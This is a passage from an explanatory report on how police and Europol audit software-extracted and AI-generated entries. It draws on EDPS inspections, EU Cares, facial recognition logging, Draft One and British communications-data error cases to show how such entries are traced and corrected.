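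Europol promised to verify every result, but it could not yet let an auditor check that it had done so. The EDPS noted that Europol's auditing system, the Unified Auditing Solution, did not yet offer audit capabilities, and urged Europol to add them and to use equivalent measures in the meantime.

### The policy of June 2021

In January 2021 Europol told the EDPS that it did not intend to adopt a specific policy on using operational data to train and test models, but it adopted one five months later. Europol's *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021) requires a human to validate any output before it goes into an operational analysis or another report. It also requires reviewers to give feedback on false positives and false negatives for retraining, and requires Europol to record that feedback.

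These rules partly answer the EDPS's two questions. They place the check before analysis and reporting, but do not clearly require it before an entry becomes searchable. The published policy does not require anyone to read material that the model did not return, so reviewers' feedback will probably include few false negatives, such as relevant messages that the model missed.

The policy repeats the claim that human validation ensures "faultless" output, but says elsewhere that a model can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Its example is a model that searches a very large dataset for images of torture. Such images are rare, so the model's accuracy may be comparatively low, but investigators may still find it useful.

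This is a sensible reason to use an imperfect model, but a "faultless" result can still be incomplete. Suppose a dataset contains 200 images of torture and the model returns 2,000 images, including 150 of the 200. A reviewer who makes no mistakes will discard the 1,850 false results and keep the 150 true ones. Precision is then 100%, but recall is 75%, and nobody has seen the other 50 images. Europol could call the list of 150 faultless, but an investigator would be wrong to assume it was complete.

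The policy's section on auditing is stricter than its section on human intervention. Europol must log all processing of personal data in the development and use of these tools. Only nominated security and data protection staff may open the logs, and Europol also logs what these staff do so that others can audit them. The policy adopts the EDPS's recommendation that the auditing system should be able to trace data from the models through the operational databases. Where a tool cannot send its logs to that system, Europol must keep them locally.

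An access log can show that an analyst opened a message at 10:14, but to audit the review, an auditor also needs the model's proposal, the model's confidence level and the analyst's decision. The published text, parts of which Europol has blacked out, does not list these details, set a target for the catch rate or require anyone to measure it.

According to Europol's *DPO Annual Report 2021*, written by its data protection officer, the agency also had a small data quality team, which was meant as a second level of assurance on top of the checks that every analyst makes daily. Europol appointed a coordinator for the work in June 2020 and decided in November 2021 to add two more people. The coordinator reported each month on matters such as file labelling, access rights, and the rejection and deletion of data.

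The monthly reports were mainly about whether Europol was allowed to hold the data, which is a separate question from whether software had read the source correctly. The team also worked in the same directorate as the analysts. In the Irish lawsuit described earlier, checkers had an incentive to find few errors in work their own side needed to defend, which is a reason to be careful with this arrangement.

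### The September 2021 inspection

The EncroChat project ended before anyone inspected it, and Europol never used the models in operations. Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025), from the same journalistic investigation as Computer Weekly's article, dates the end to February 2021, after the EDPS had signalled that it would monitor the work more closely. Ten EDPS inspectors visited Europol's headquarters in The Hague that September.

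The inspectors found that Europol had produced almost no documentation on monitoring the training while it was developing the models. All the development documents the EDPS received were written after the work had stopped, and they covered only part of what the team had done. The inspectors also found that Europol had not considered the risks of bias or poor statistical accuracy. Computer Weekly reports that Europol's analysts thought there was little risk of a model wrongly implicating somebody.

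That view may have been right, since people were supposed to check the output and the models never went into use. But nobody could confirm it from documents Europol wrote afterwards. An account written later depends on memory, and the people writing it know which questions the supervisor has asked. A dated log entry is better evidence because it was made without knowledge of what an auditor would later look for.

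Logging also came up in the EDPS's wider supervision of Europol. In *12th Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*, EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski (2023) told members of the European and national parliaments that the 2021 annual inspection had led to two investigations and one pre-investigation. These concerned recurring deficiencies in Europol's risk assessments, the logging of its access to national and international information systems, and whether it had assigned data to the correct analysis project. He said that earlier audits had ended in non-binding recommendations, but that signs of a breach would now lead directly to an investigation.

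In the meantime, a reform in June 2022 had given Europol a clear mandate to develop and use such models. By February 2025 it had sent the EDPS ten impact assessments, seven of them for models already in development. In May 2025 the EDPS published its *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025), more than four years after Europol first asked for advice on the toolbox.

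### EU Cares

Since October 2023 Europol has used a system called EU Cares to handle child-abuse referrals from NCMEC in the United States. The system downloads each referral, compares the details with Europol's databases and forwards the result to police in the member states, often within minutes. Analysts used to do all this by hand, but Solomon reports that the number of referrals grew until they could not keep up.

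Europol's director told lawmakers that the system had delivered 780,000 referrals by January 2025. That is more than 1,500 a day. Checking them by hand would take about 130 hours a day, assuming five minutes each, so the case for automation is strong. A delay could also leave a child with an abuser for longer.

Europol's own assessment identified the two main risks as incorrect data from NCMEC and incorrect matches with Europol's databases. These errors need different checks. A reviewer can find a false match by comparing the referral with the Europol record, but if the referral names the wrong person, the two may still agree.

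According to Computer Weekly, the EDPS found that Europol had "failed to fully assess the risks" of automating these steps, and asked for more safeguards. Besides the "unconfirmed" mark mentioned earlier, Europol agreed to add stronger alerts for anomalies and to improve how it removes withdrawn referrals.

Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG)*, urged police to keep data generated as a machine's "hint" separate from data known to be accurate, which is the general reason for such a mark. The mark does not make anyone check the entry, so an auditor would want to know who can remove it, what that person must look at first, and how many entries still carry it after a year. Officers may also stop noticing the word "unconfirmed" if almost every entry carries it.

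Europol leaves it to the member states to decide whether a referral is valid. It also told the journalists that human experts control any output from AI tools before it is used in analysis or other support activities. It is hard to see how this applies to a system that forwards results within minutes, unless Europol does not count EU Cares as an AI tool or forwarding as a support activity. An auditor should settle this before looking at any log, because it determines whether Europol's statement covers 780,000 referrals or none of them.

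There is no public figure for how many EU Cares referrals contain an error. The German federal police told the journalists that 99,375 of the 205,728 reports they received in 2024, or 48.3%, were not relevant under criminal law. Solomon's version describes the same reports as having no investigative value, which is slightly different because a report can describe a crime without giving investigators a lead.

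The 48.3% shows how many reports can turn out to be irrelevant once national police look at them, and so how much harm a label like "suspect" could do if software attached it on arrival. It is not an error rate for EU Cares, because Germany receives these reports directly from NCMEC without using Europol's system. It also doesn't measure extraction errors. Software may copy every detail correctly from a report about a photo that turns out to be legal, and a report about a real crime can point to the wrong person, for example when an email account has been stolen.

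Europol could calculate a proper error rate if national police told it what they found. For each referral, it would need to record separately whether the person was correctly identified, whether the match was right and whether the content was illegal. This would prevent the confusion over the German figure.

The EDPS examined referrals from private organisations again when it inspected Europol in July 2025. It found that Europol did not adequately document how it checks that child-abuse data from private parties fall within its legal mandate, and did not consistently verify such data on arrival. The published summary does not mention EU Cares, but the data concerned may include NCMEC's referrals, since NCMEC is a private organisation.

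### Face matches in the 2025 inspection

The same inspection examined Europol's central facial recognition system, where trained staff review the software's candidate matches. The summary, published in April 2026, does not name the product, but it is probably NeoFace Watch, which Europol bought from the Japanese company NEC in October 2024. Although the system compares faces and extracts nothing from text, auditing it raises the same question of whether people catch the software's mistakes.

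The inspectors reported that the peer review by trained facial reviewers and biometric experts "did not raise any specific issue". This is a better result than Europol had in 2021, because the inspectors examined a working process rather than a plan. However, the summary does not include the share of errors the reviewers caught. The Australian passport staff described earlier also followed an established process, and they were right less than half the time. Specialist examiners did much better than those staff, so the training of Europol's reviewers counts in their favour.

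Several of the inspectors' other findings limit what anyone can learn about those reviewers. The logs did not record the match score, which is the software's measure of how alike two faces are, or the order in which candidates appeared. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often reviewers chose the first candidate in 400 searches where they declared a match. Without the candidate order, the auditor cannot work this out from the logs. Even if the auditor learned from another source that the answer was 360, the software may be good at putting the right person first, or reviewers may tend to pick whoever is at the top.

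To separate the two explanations, Europol could shuffle the candidates in some searches. Reviewers who still chose the highest-scoring candidate wherever that face appeared would be responding to the faces or to a displayed score, while those who often chose whoever now came first would be responding to the position. Both the first count and the experiment require the system to log the candidates' scores and the order in which they were shown.

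The system also returned 50 candidates for every search. The EDPS had recommended a minimum score, a limit on the number of candidates, or both. A long list gives the reviewer more chances to find the right person, but also more chances to pick the wrong one. If the person is not in the database at all, every candidate is wrong. Assume that a reviewer has a 0.5% chance of wrongly accepting each face:

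- 8 candidates: 1 − 0.995⁸ = about 4% chance of a false match
- 50 candidates: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = about 22% chance of a false match

The real increase is probably smaller, because faces further down the list look less like the person sought. Europol could work out a sensible cut-off by comparing the scores of confirmed matches and rejected candidates from its own searches, but its logs did not contain the scores.

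Another finding was that, by default, the system kept only the latest 250,000 log entries instead of those from the last three years. If it wrote 1,000 entries a day, for example, the log would go back about eight months. A person who learned of a false match two years later might then find that the record of how it happened no longer existed. Europol also could not produce log records proving that it had deleted facial images once the retention period for a case had expired.

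At the time of the inspection, Europol was still running an older facial recognition system alongside the new one. The older system was generating leads with an older model and with photos that did not meet Europol's current quality standard. An auditor therefore needs to know which system produced a match, because an overall catch rate would mix the two. Poor photos can greatly increase errors. Computer Weekly cites tests by the US standards agency NIST in which NEC's algorithm had an identification error rate of up to 38% on photos taken in poor light. NEC replied that NIST's latest round had ranked its product the most accurate in the world, and that a British laboratory had found no false identifications in live use under typical conditions.

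The inspection ended with 29 recommendations covering facial recognition and three other areas. It also examined searches of the Schengen Information System, a shared European database of alerts on people and objects. The EDPS considered the search process mature but found that Europol lacked the staff to monitor it proactively, so Europol mostly monitored it in response to events. This finding applies to audits generally, because logs have little value if they are read only after a complaint.

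### Who gets to see the records

The EDPS can demand access to Europol's data and premises, but the public sees much less of what it finds. In *EDPS inspection Europol Encrochat SkyECC #2*, a published exchange of letters, Berthélémy (2023) asked for an inspection report on Europol's part in investigating EncroChat and two other encrypted services. The EDPS released the report without its findings, recommendations or required actions. By her account, the EDPS feared publishing them would create distrust and make Europol less cooperative. She objected that Europol has a legal duty to cooperate and that the fieldwork had ended in September 2021.

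Secrecy has some justification during an inspection. Details of a search tool could also help a criminal evade it, which is the reason Europol gives for withholding its impact assessments. But a catch rate, or the number of entries that nobody reviewed, would help a criminal very little. A police body could publish those figures and keep the rest of the report confidential.

Europol's other overseers have weaker powers. Its fundamental rights officer gives non-binding opinions, and has written in many of them that no tools yet exist to assess how AI affects fundamental rights. The group of national and European parliamentarians that scrutinises Europol can ask questions and request documents. Solomon writes that when its members asked for a detailed report on the AI programme, they received four pages of general description.

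This leaves most of the work to the EDPS, which is also becoming the market surveillance authority under the AI Act for AI systems that EU bodies use. In that role, it will check whether high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. The EDPS has set up an AI unit for this and is preparing to supervise systems in law enforcement, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). However, the rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply, and many extractors may fall outside them.

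An audit also covers only the systems that the auditor knows about. Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT* describes a Europol network that held petabytes of crime data, including phone records and identity documents, and operated for years without scrutiny from regulators. Some of the data concerned people who were not suspected of any crime. If analysts can copy extracted entries to such a network, even a complete official log may omit much of what happens to them. The EU is now considering a proposal to expand Europol's powers, and Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that the EDPS has called for robust safeguards and real oversight to accompany them.

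### Draft One and the value of the first draft

Police in the United States face a similar question about reports that software drafts for them. A log of the required edits in Draft One, the Axon system described earlier, could not show whether the officer had read the rest of the draft.

Suppose an auditor compares the first drafts of 200 reports with the signed versions and the recordings. The drafts contain 60 errors, of which 24 are still there in the signed versions, and the officers have added 6 errors of their own:

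Catch rate = (60 − 24) ÷ 60 = 60%

If the agency has kept only the signed reports, the auditor will find 30 errors and have no way to tell who or what introduced them. The program could be poor and the officers careful in correcting it, or the program could be good and the officers careless in what they sign. The agency would need better software in the first case and better review in the second.

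California's rule on keeping first drafts makes this comparison possible. Utah's law does not require agencies to keep them.

Planted errors could measure officers' attention more directly, as seeded errors do for extracted entries. They carry a greater risk here, because an error that the officer overlooks could end up in a signed police report and then in court. The software would have to block the signature until someone had removed the error, and record whether the officer found it unaided. An absurd sentence would test only whether the officer had glanced at the page. Swapping the roles of two people would test attention much better, but it would also be much more dangerous if the software failed to block the signature.

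Police may dislike keeping drafts because defence lawyers could ask for them and question an officer about every change. Some of those questions would waste the court's time. But if the draft attributed a threat to the defendant, the recording shows that someone else made it, and the officer signed anyway, the defendant has a strong interest in seeing the draft.

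## Tracing and correcting an entry that passed review

If an audit reveals that a reviewer accepted a wrong entry, other people have probably already used it. Correcting the entry in the database doesn't correct the copies they made or the conclusions they drew. The force has to find those too, and how hard that is depends on what it recorded at the time.

### One wrong phone number

In the burglary report, Mr Lis rang the victim from 07700 900142. Suppose the scanner misreads this as 07700 900742 and the extractor assigns the number to Danny, the suspect. The reviewer compares the digits with the scanner's text, finds that they match, and accepts the entry. The incorrect number belongs to Owen Price, a plumber in the next county who has nothing to do with the burglary.

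A week later an analyst makes a link chart, a diagram that joins people, places and phone numbers appearing in the same records. The software draws a line from Danny to the wrong number, and another from that number to Mr Price's two-year-old police report that someone had stolen his van, so the chart now connects a burglar with the van theft.

The analyst searches other databases and asks the phone company who holds the number. The company correctly names Owen Price and gives his address. The unknown suspect now has a full name, and because the name came from a reliable source, it looks like confirmation.

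Mr Price lives in another police area, so the analyst sends the force there the message "Owen Price, believed to be Danny, suspect in a burglary." Finally, an officer writes in the case file that phone records identify the suspect as Owen Price. Everyone after the reviewer has worked accurately from the information they had. The message and the case file do not contain the misread number, so a search for it will not find them.

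### Finding every copy

A provenance record is the part of the review log that covers one entry, including its source passage, the software version and the reviewer's decision. To help with corrections, the record also needs a reference number that stays with every copy of the entry and a list of who received copies.

Suppose an officer visits Mr Price, who can prove that he was abroad on the night of the burglary. The officer opens the provenance record, looks at the image of the original page and sees that the number ends in 142. Staff then list everything that cites the entry, including the chart, the phone company's answer, the message and the case file, and call the other force the same day.

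Without the record, the officer knows that Mr Price is the wrong man but not how his name got into the file. A search for the wrong number finds the chart and the phone company's reply but misses the message and the case file, which give only his name. The search also finds the report about the stolen van, where the number is correct, and someone in a hurry might delete it. The EDPS had this problem in mind when it asked Europol to mark machine-derived data.

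A provenance record can also help staff find other errors with the same cause. British reports on communications data show why this matters. Communications data is information about a call or internet connection other than its content, such as who holds a phone number or which household was using an internet (IP) address at a given time. Police request it from phone and internet companies and must report their mistakes to an oversight body, which was the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO) until 2017 and has since been the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

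IOCCO's *Half-yearly report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2015) says that a human error usually causes one wrong disclosure, while a technical error can cause many. The 2015 figures in IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016) support this. Fourteen serious human errors led to three cases in which police searched the homes of unconnected people or arrested them. Nine technical errors produced 2,036 wrong disclosures. Staff caught most of these before anyone acted on them, but two of the nine errors led to 14 searches or arrests.

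An extractor is more like the technical systems in that it repeats its errors. If one version drops the last digit of any phone number that runs over a line break, it will do so in every report where that happens. If each entry records the version that produced it, a force can list the affected entries in minutes. IPCO describes a 2017 case in which an internet company had changed its timestamps from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock without telling the authorities or marking them AM or PM. To find the resulting errors, every public authority had to fill in a questionnaire. This turned up 173 incidents involving the company, 153 of which contained no error.

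The correction also has to persist when the force reprocesses its old reports with a new extractor, because the same smudged digit may produce the same wrong entry. Linking the correction to the source passage lets the system block that entry. System records can't track printouts or photos on people's phones, but a log of who opened the entry shows whom to ask about them.

### What "human verified" tells the next user

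If the database displays "human verified" beside a wrong number, an officer with little time will reasonably check entries that nobody has reviewed instead. The label does not show that the reviewer compared the number only with the scanner's text, or that nobody checked whose number it was. How officers would react is inferred from the evidence on automation bias and from the concern in litigation that checkers follow a decision they already know about.

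Whether the label does harm depends on how much rechecking it replaces. In the running example, the extractor outputs 4,000 spurious entries. Assume that officers would recheck half of all unreviewed entries before using them but only one in ten of those marked "human verified", and that rechecking always reveals an error. The number of spurious entries that officers use unchecked is then:

- No review: 4,000 × 50% = 2,000
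- Review with a 75% catch rate: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- Review with a 31% catch rate: 2,760 × 90% = about 2,480

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 31% of rule errors. At that rate, reviewing entries and labelling them as reviewed would leave officers relying on more wrong entries than not reviewing them at all. This is most likely with roles. A better label would state what the reviewer did, for example "digits checked against the scanned page, owner not checked".

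IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016 describes a case in which a police force misunderstood how IP addresses work and changed the dates in its request, so the results had nothing to do with its investigation. It sent them to two other forces in an intelligence package. One noticed the error when it reviewed the package, but the other had already searched a property and arrested an innocent person. A recipient can catch a mistake that the sender missed, but a label that discourages rechecking makes this less likely.

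That year the commissioner called on police to stop assuming that technical intelligence is always correct. IOCCO found that police sometimes skipped the usual corroboration when children lived at the address, because they did not want to leave a child at risk while they checked. This is understandable, but it means the entries with the gravest consequences may get the least checking.

### What one wrong identifier has done

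Staff often have to retype the details for a communications data request from crime or intelligence reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Innocent people arrested following surveillance blunders, IPCO reveals*. In effect, they do by hand what an extractor does. People made most of the mistakes described below, so a force cannot assume that manual entry is error-free when comparing it with an extractor.

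The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* counts 1,730 errors that led to wrongly obtained data, equal to 0.5% of the 345,567 authorisations that year. Investigators and the specialists who submit their requests entered the wrong identifier, such as a phone number, in 631 cases and the wrong time or date in 405. Phone and internet companies caused 360 of the errors. According to the report, people usually notice a mistyped identifier before it does any harm.

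The 0.5% figure is not a fair benchmark for an extractor because it covers only errors that somebody noticed, and specialists had handled the requests before they went out. A force that wants to know whether software does better than its staff should give both the same reports and score their output against the same reference set.

Some human errors closely resemble software errors. In a 2011 investigation into indecent images of children, an applicant ran an IP address, date and time together into one string. In IPCO's version, which uses made-up figures, an address ending in .15 on 19 April became one ending in .151 on 9 April. Another force received the result and arrested an innocent person. A badly written character pattern could split the string in the same way.

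In another case, an applicant left a full stop out of a username, and the inquiry led to the home of an innocent man. The inquiry began in 2013, and another authority took it over in 2016 and made the arrest. IPCO did not hear of the error until September 2017. Such an error is difficult to trace after four years unless someone kept the original message with the request.

A wrong identifier often leads to a real person, who may seem to fit. An extra letter in a missing person's username led police to someone with the same last name. IPCO found that several mistakes in entering a request during a hacking investigation had sent officers to three addresses. One was close to a potential suspect's home, and officers arrested a person they later eliminated from the inquiry. An analyst who finds that Owen Price lives a few streets from an earlier burglary might similarly be persuaded that he fits,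 though many other people live there.

Errors can have severe consequences. IOCCO wrote in its 2016 report that people wrongly arrested for child sexual exploitation had their children taken into care and had to tell their employers. It praised Nigel Lang, who was one of those wrongly arrested, for speaking about it publicly. Errors can also harm people the police are trying to reach. In 2016, five serious errors delayed a check on a vulnerable person.

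The table gives the outcomes for four years. The 2017 outcomes are from The Independent and the rest from IOCCO and IPCO.

| Year | Errors reported | Judged serious | Unconnected people searched, arrested or interviewed | Unconnected people visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 23 | 17 instances | 6 instances |
| 2016 | About 1,200 | 29 | 7 cases | 9 cases |
| 2017 | 926 | 24 | 11 cases, 19 people | 7 cases, 10 people |
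| 2024 | 1,730 | 0 | None in the nine cases investigated | 4 of the nine cases investigated |

Police still visited the wrong people in 2024, but the number of serious errors fell to zero. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner may call an error serious only if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm, and he decided that none of the 2024 visits had. In the earlier years, a visit was enough to make an error serious. *Report published on use of covert powers* (Jacques, 2022) reports that 29 investigations in 2020 found significant harm in four cases.

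IOCCO's remedies would help with extracted entries too. It wanted staff to copy and paste identifiers or enter them only once, and to compare the results with the original request before acting. It also wanted the people processing a request to be able to see the source material. By 2016 its inspectors found that applicants commonly attached a digital copy or screenshot, which works as a simple provenance record. Entering a number only once prevents new typing errors, but any error in the first version passes to every later system.

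### Telling recipients and correcting the data

Article 7 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires a quality check and reliability information before data is shared. If a force later discovers that it sent incorrect data, it must notify the recipient without delay. British law imposes similar duties.

In one of the 2024 cases, police looking for a missing person obtained a phone's location and passed the incident to the force for that area. When staff rechecked the original call data, they found that the last digit of the phone number was wrong. They immediately contacted the other force and cancelled the request, and the missing person turned up safe nearby. Fast notification worked here because staff still had the original data and knew exactly who had received the result.

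Reliability information helps only if somebody reads it. In another 2024 case, an internet company supplied a shortened IP address and said so in a declaration attached to the data. Officers still went to a physical address and questioned the people there about child grooming. A system could make such a warning harder to overlook by showing it beside the entry whenever anyone opens or exports it.

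Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and requires erasure if the police have no lawful basis for holding the data. The force must tell the authority that supplied the wrong data and every recipient, and each recipient must then correct or erase its own copy. If the second force has passed Mr Price's name to a third, the correction must follow the same route, and it will stop at the first force that kept no list of recipients. Article 25 therefore also matters, because it requires logs of disclosures that identify the recipients as far as possible.

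Article 16 allows a force to restrict the use of data instead of erasing them if it must keep them as evidence, or if the person disputes their accuracy and nobody can establish who is right. In the burglary case, the force should stop searches from returning Mr Price as a suspect but keep a locked copy of the original entry with the correction, so that it can later explain why officers knocked on his door.

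### Why people seldom learn about an entry

The person named in an entry is often best placed to spot the mistake. In a 2016 case that IOCCO describes, police searched a man's home and arrested him at work. His denial was credible, so an officer rechecked the data and noticed that the subscriber's name was linked to a different house number in the same street. The company that sold the broadband package had recorded the wrong number when the subscriber signed up. The man could deny the accusation only because police had arrested him. Someone wrongly listed as a suspect in a database has no reason to object if the listing has no visible consequence.

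The directive gives people a right to ask what data the police hold about them. But Article 15 lets member states restrict this right where necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect other people. A force that refuses access must normally say so in writing and explain why, but it may withhold the reasons, or even the fact that it has refused, if disclosing either would undermine the purpose of the restriction. The person can then ask the data protection authority to carry out a check for them, and the authority may confirm that it has done so without revealing what it found.

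An applicant who asks about an error may learn very little. In Britain in November 2023, a Mr Horsfall asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner whether anyone had reported errors in disclosing to Merseyside Police calls between him and his lawyers. The commissioner would neither confirm nor deny it. A court refused him permission to challenge this response, and the Information Commissioner's Office decided that it complied with data protection law. Someone asking about an extracted entry could receive the same answer, although this case did not involve an extractor.

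Some of this secrecy is justified. If a force had to tell every suspect about every entry, a burglar could send a request each month to find out whether police were getting closer to him. The case for secrecy is much weaker once the force knows that it has the wrong person, because it no longer has an investigation of that person to protect. Telling Mr Price might still reveal something about the inquiry into Danny, so the force could wait to tell him until that inquiry ends.

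Under the 2016 Act, the commissioner must inform someone of a serious error if he considers it in the public interest to do so. In one case, the commissioner's office notified a person whom police had wrongly arrested and explained the right to apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The duty does not cover errors that cause less than significant harm. McNamara (2019), in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, notes that the criteria for investigating an error are broader than the Act's definition of a serious error, so an error can be important enough to investigate without the affected person ever hearing of it. A commentary from the Bingham Centre, a British institute for the rule of law, asked the commissioner to state more clearly how often this happens.

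IOCCO warned that the tribunal can act only on a complaint from the person affected, who may well be unaware of the error. A force can partly address this problem by correcting entries without waiting for a complaint, since its duty to keep accurate data does not depend on one.

### Disclosure to the defence

A defence lawyer may be the first outsider to examine an entry closely. In England and Wales, the prosecution must list relevant material that it does not plan to use, and disclose anything that might undermine its case or help the defence. If police later charge someone else with the burglary, the prosecution might have to disclose that a misread digit first led them to Owen Price.

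Calder and colleagues found no consensus on whether police must record, store and list the drafts, prompts and metadata that language models produce. In the Hertfordshire trial, officers had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement, which added work for the police and the Crown Prosecution Service. If the model invents a description and the officer removes it, the defence may still use the earlier version to suggest that the witness changed their story, so the force needs a record showing that the software added the description.

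An expert cannot repeat the extraction if nobody recorded the software's version and settings, or if the supplier has closed. Results are also hard to test when police pass text through several tools, such as a translation program and then a language model, without recording each one. These weaknesses can go unchallenged because most cases end without a trial. Calder and colleagues cite figures showing that 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. An invented detail in a case summary can then reach the sentencing judge without any witness being questioned about it.

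In a case with a seized phone, disclosing the log of every extraction would overwhelm both sides. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the provenance records for entries the prosecution relies on and entries that reviewers or later users corrected, and to let the defence request others.

In the West Midlands case, nobody recorded which tool had produced the false claim. An official inspection found that some of the force's intelligence was inaccurate, and the force had mistaken a football match invented by Copilot for a Google result. Even a short note of the tool and the query would have let the force trace the claim and identify what else to recheck.

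Much less is established about Derbyshire Constabulary. TechRadar's *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization*, published in November 2026, mentions an investigation into alleged misuse of AI there but reports no findings. Its writer, who helped found a company that sells investigation software, argues that unapproved tools leave no record of what staff asked or what the tools returned. This is a fair point about such tools, but the allegation is not evidence that such unrecorded use happened in Derbyshire, or that any police record was wrong.

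A more technical way to make output checkable is to tie each statement to the moment in a recording that supports it. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested this with software that describes body-worn video. The software gives each event and line of speech a start and end time, so a reviewer or defence lawyer can go straight to the footage. The researchers used an automated evaluator, which they checked against human labels, to assess whether the recording supported each event.

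In a test of four systems on 118 minutes of published recordings (27 recordings from 16 British police forces), 13.6% of the events reported by the best system overall had no support in the recording. That system also assigned 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. In a criminal case, this kind of error could make an officer's question look like a confession by the person under arrest.

The recordings were mostly high-profile incidents released by news outlets, so the rates may differ for routine footage. Two other models proposed the reference events, which people then corrected. The researchers acknowledge that this may have anchored the annotators to the models' suggestions or left events out. They measured whether the output matched the footage, but not whether people could use the timestamps to find the errors or successfully contest them. The design includes a human review, but nobody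 has tested it.
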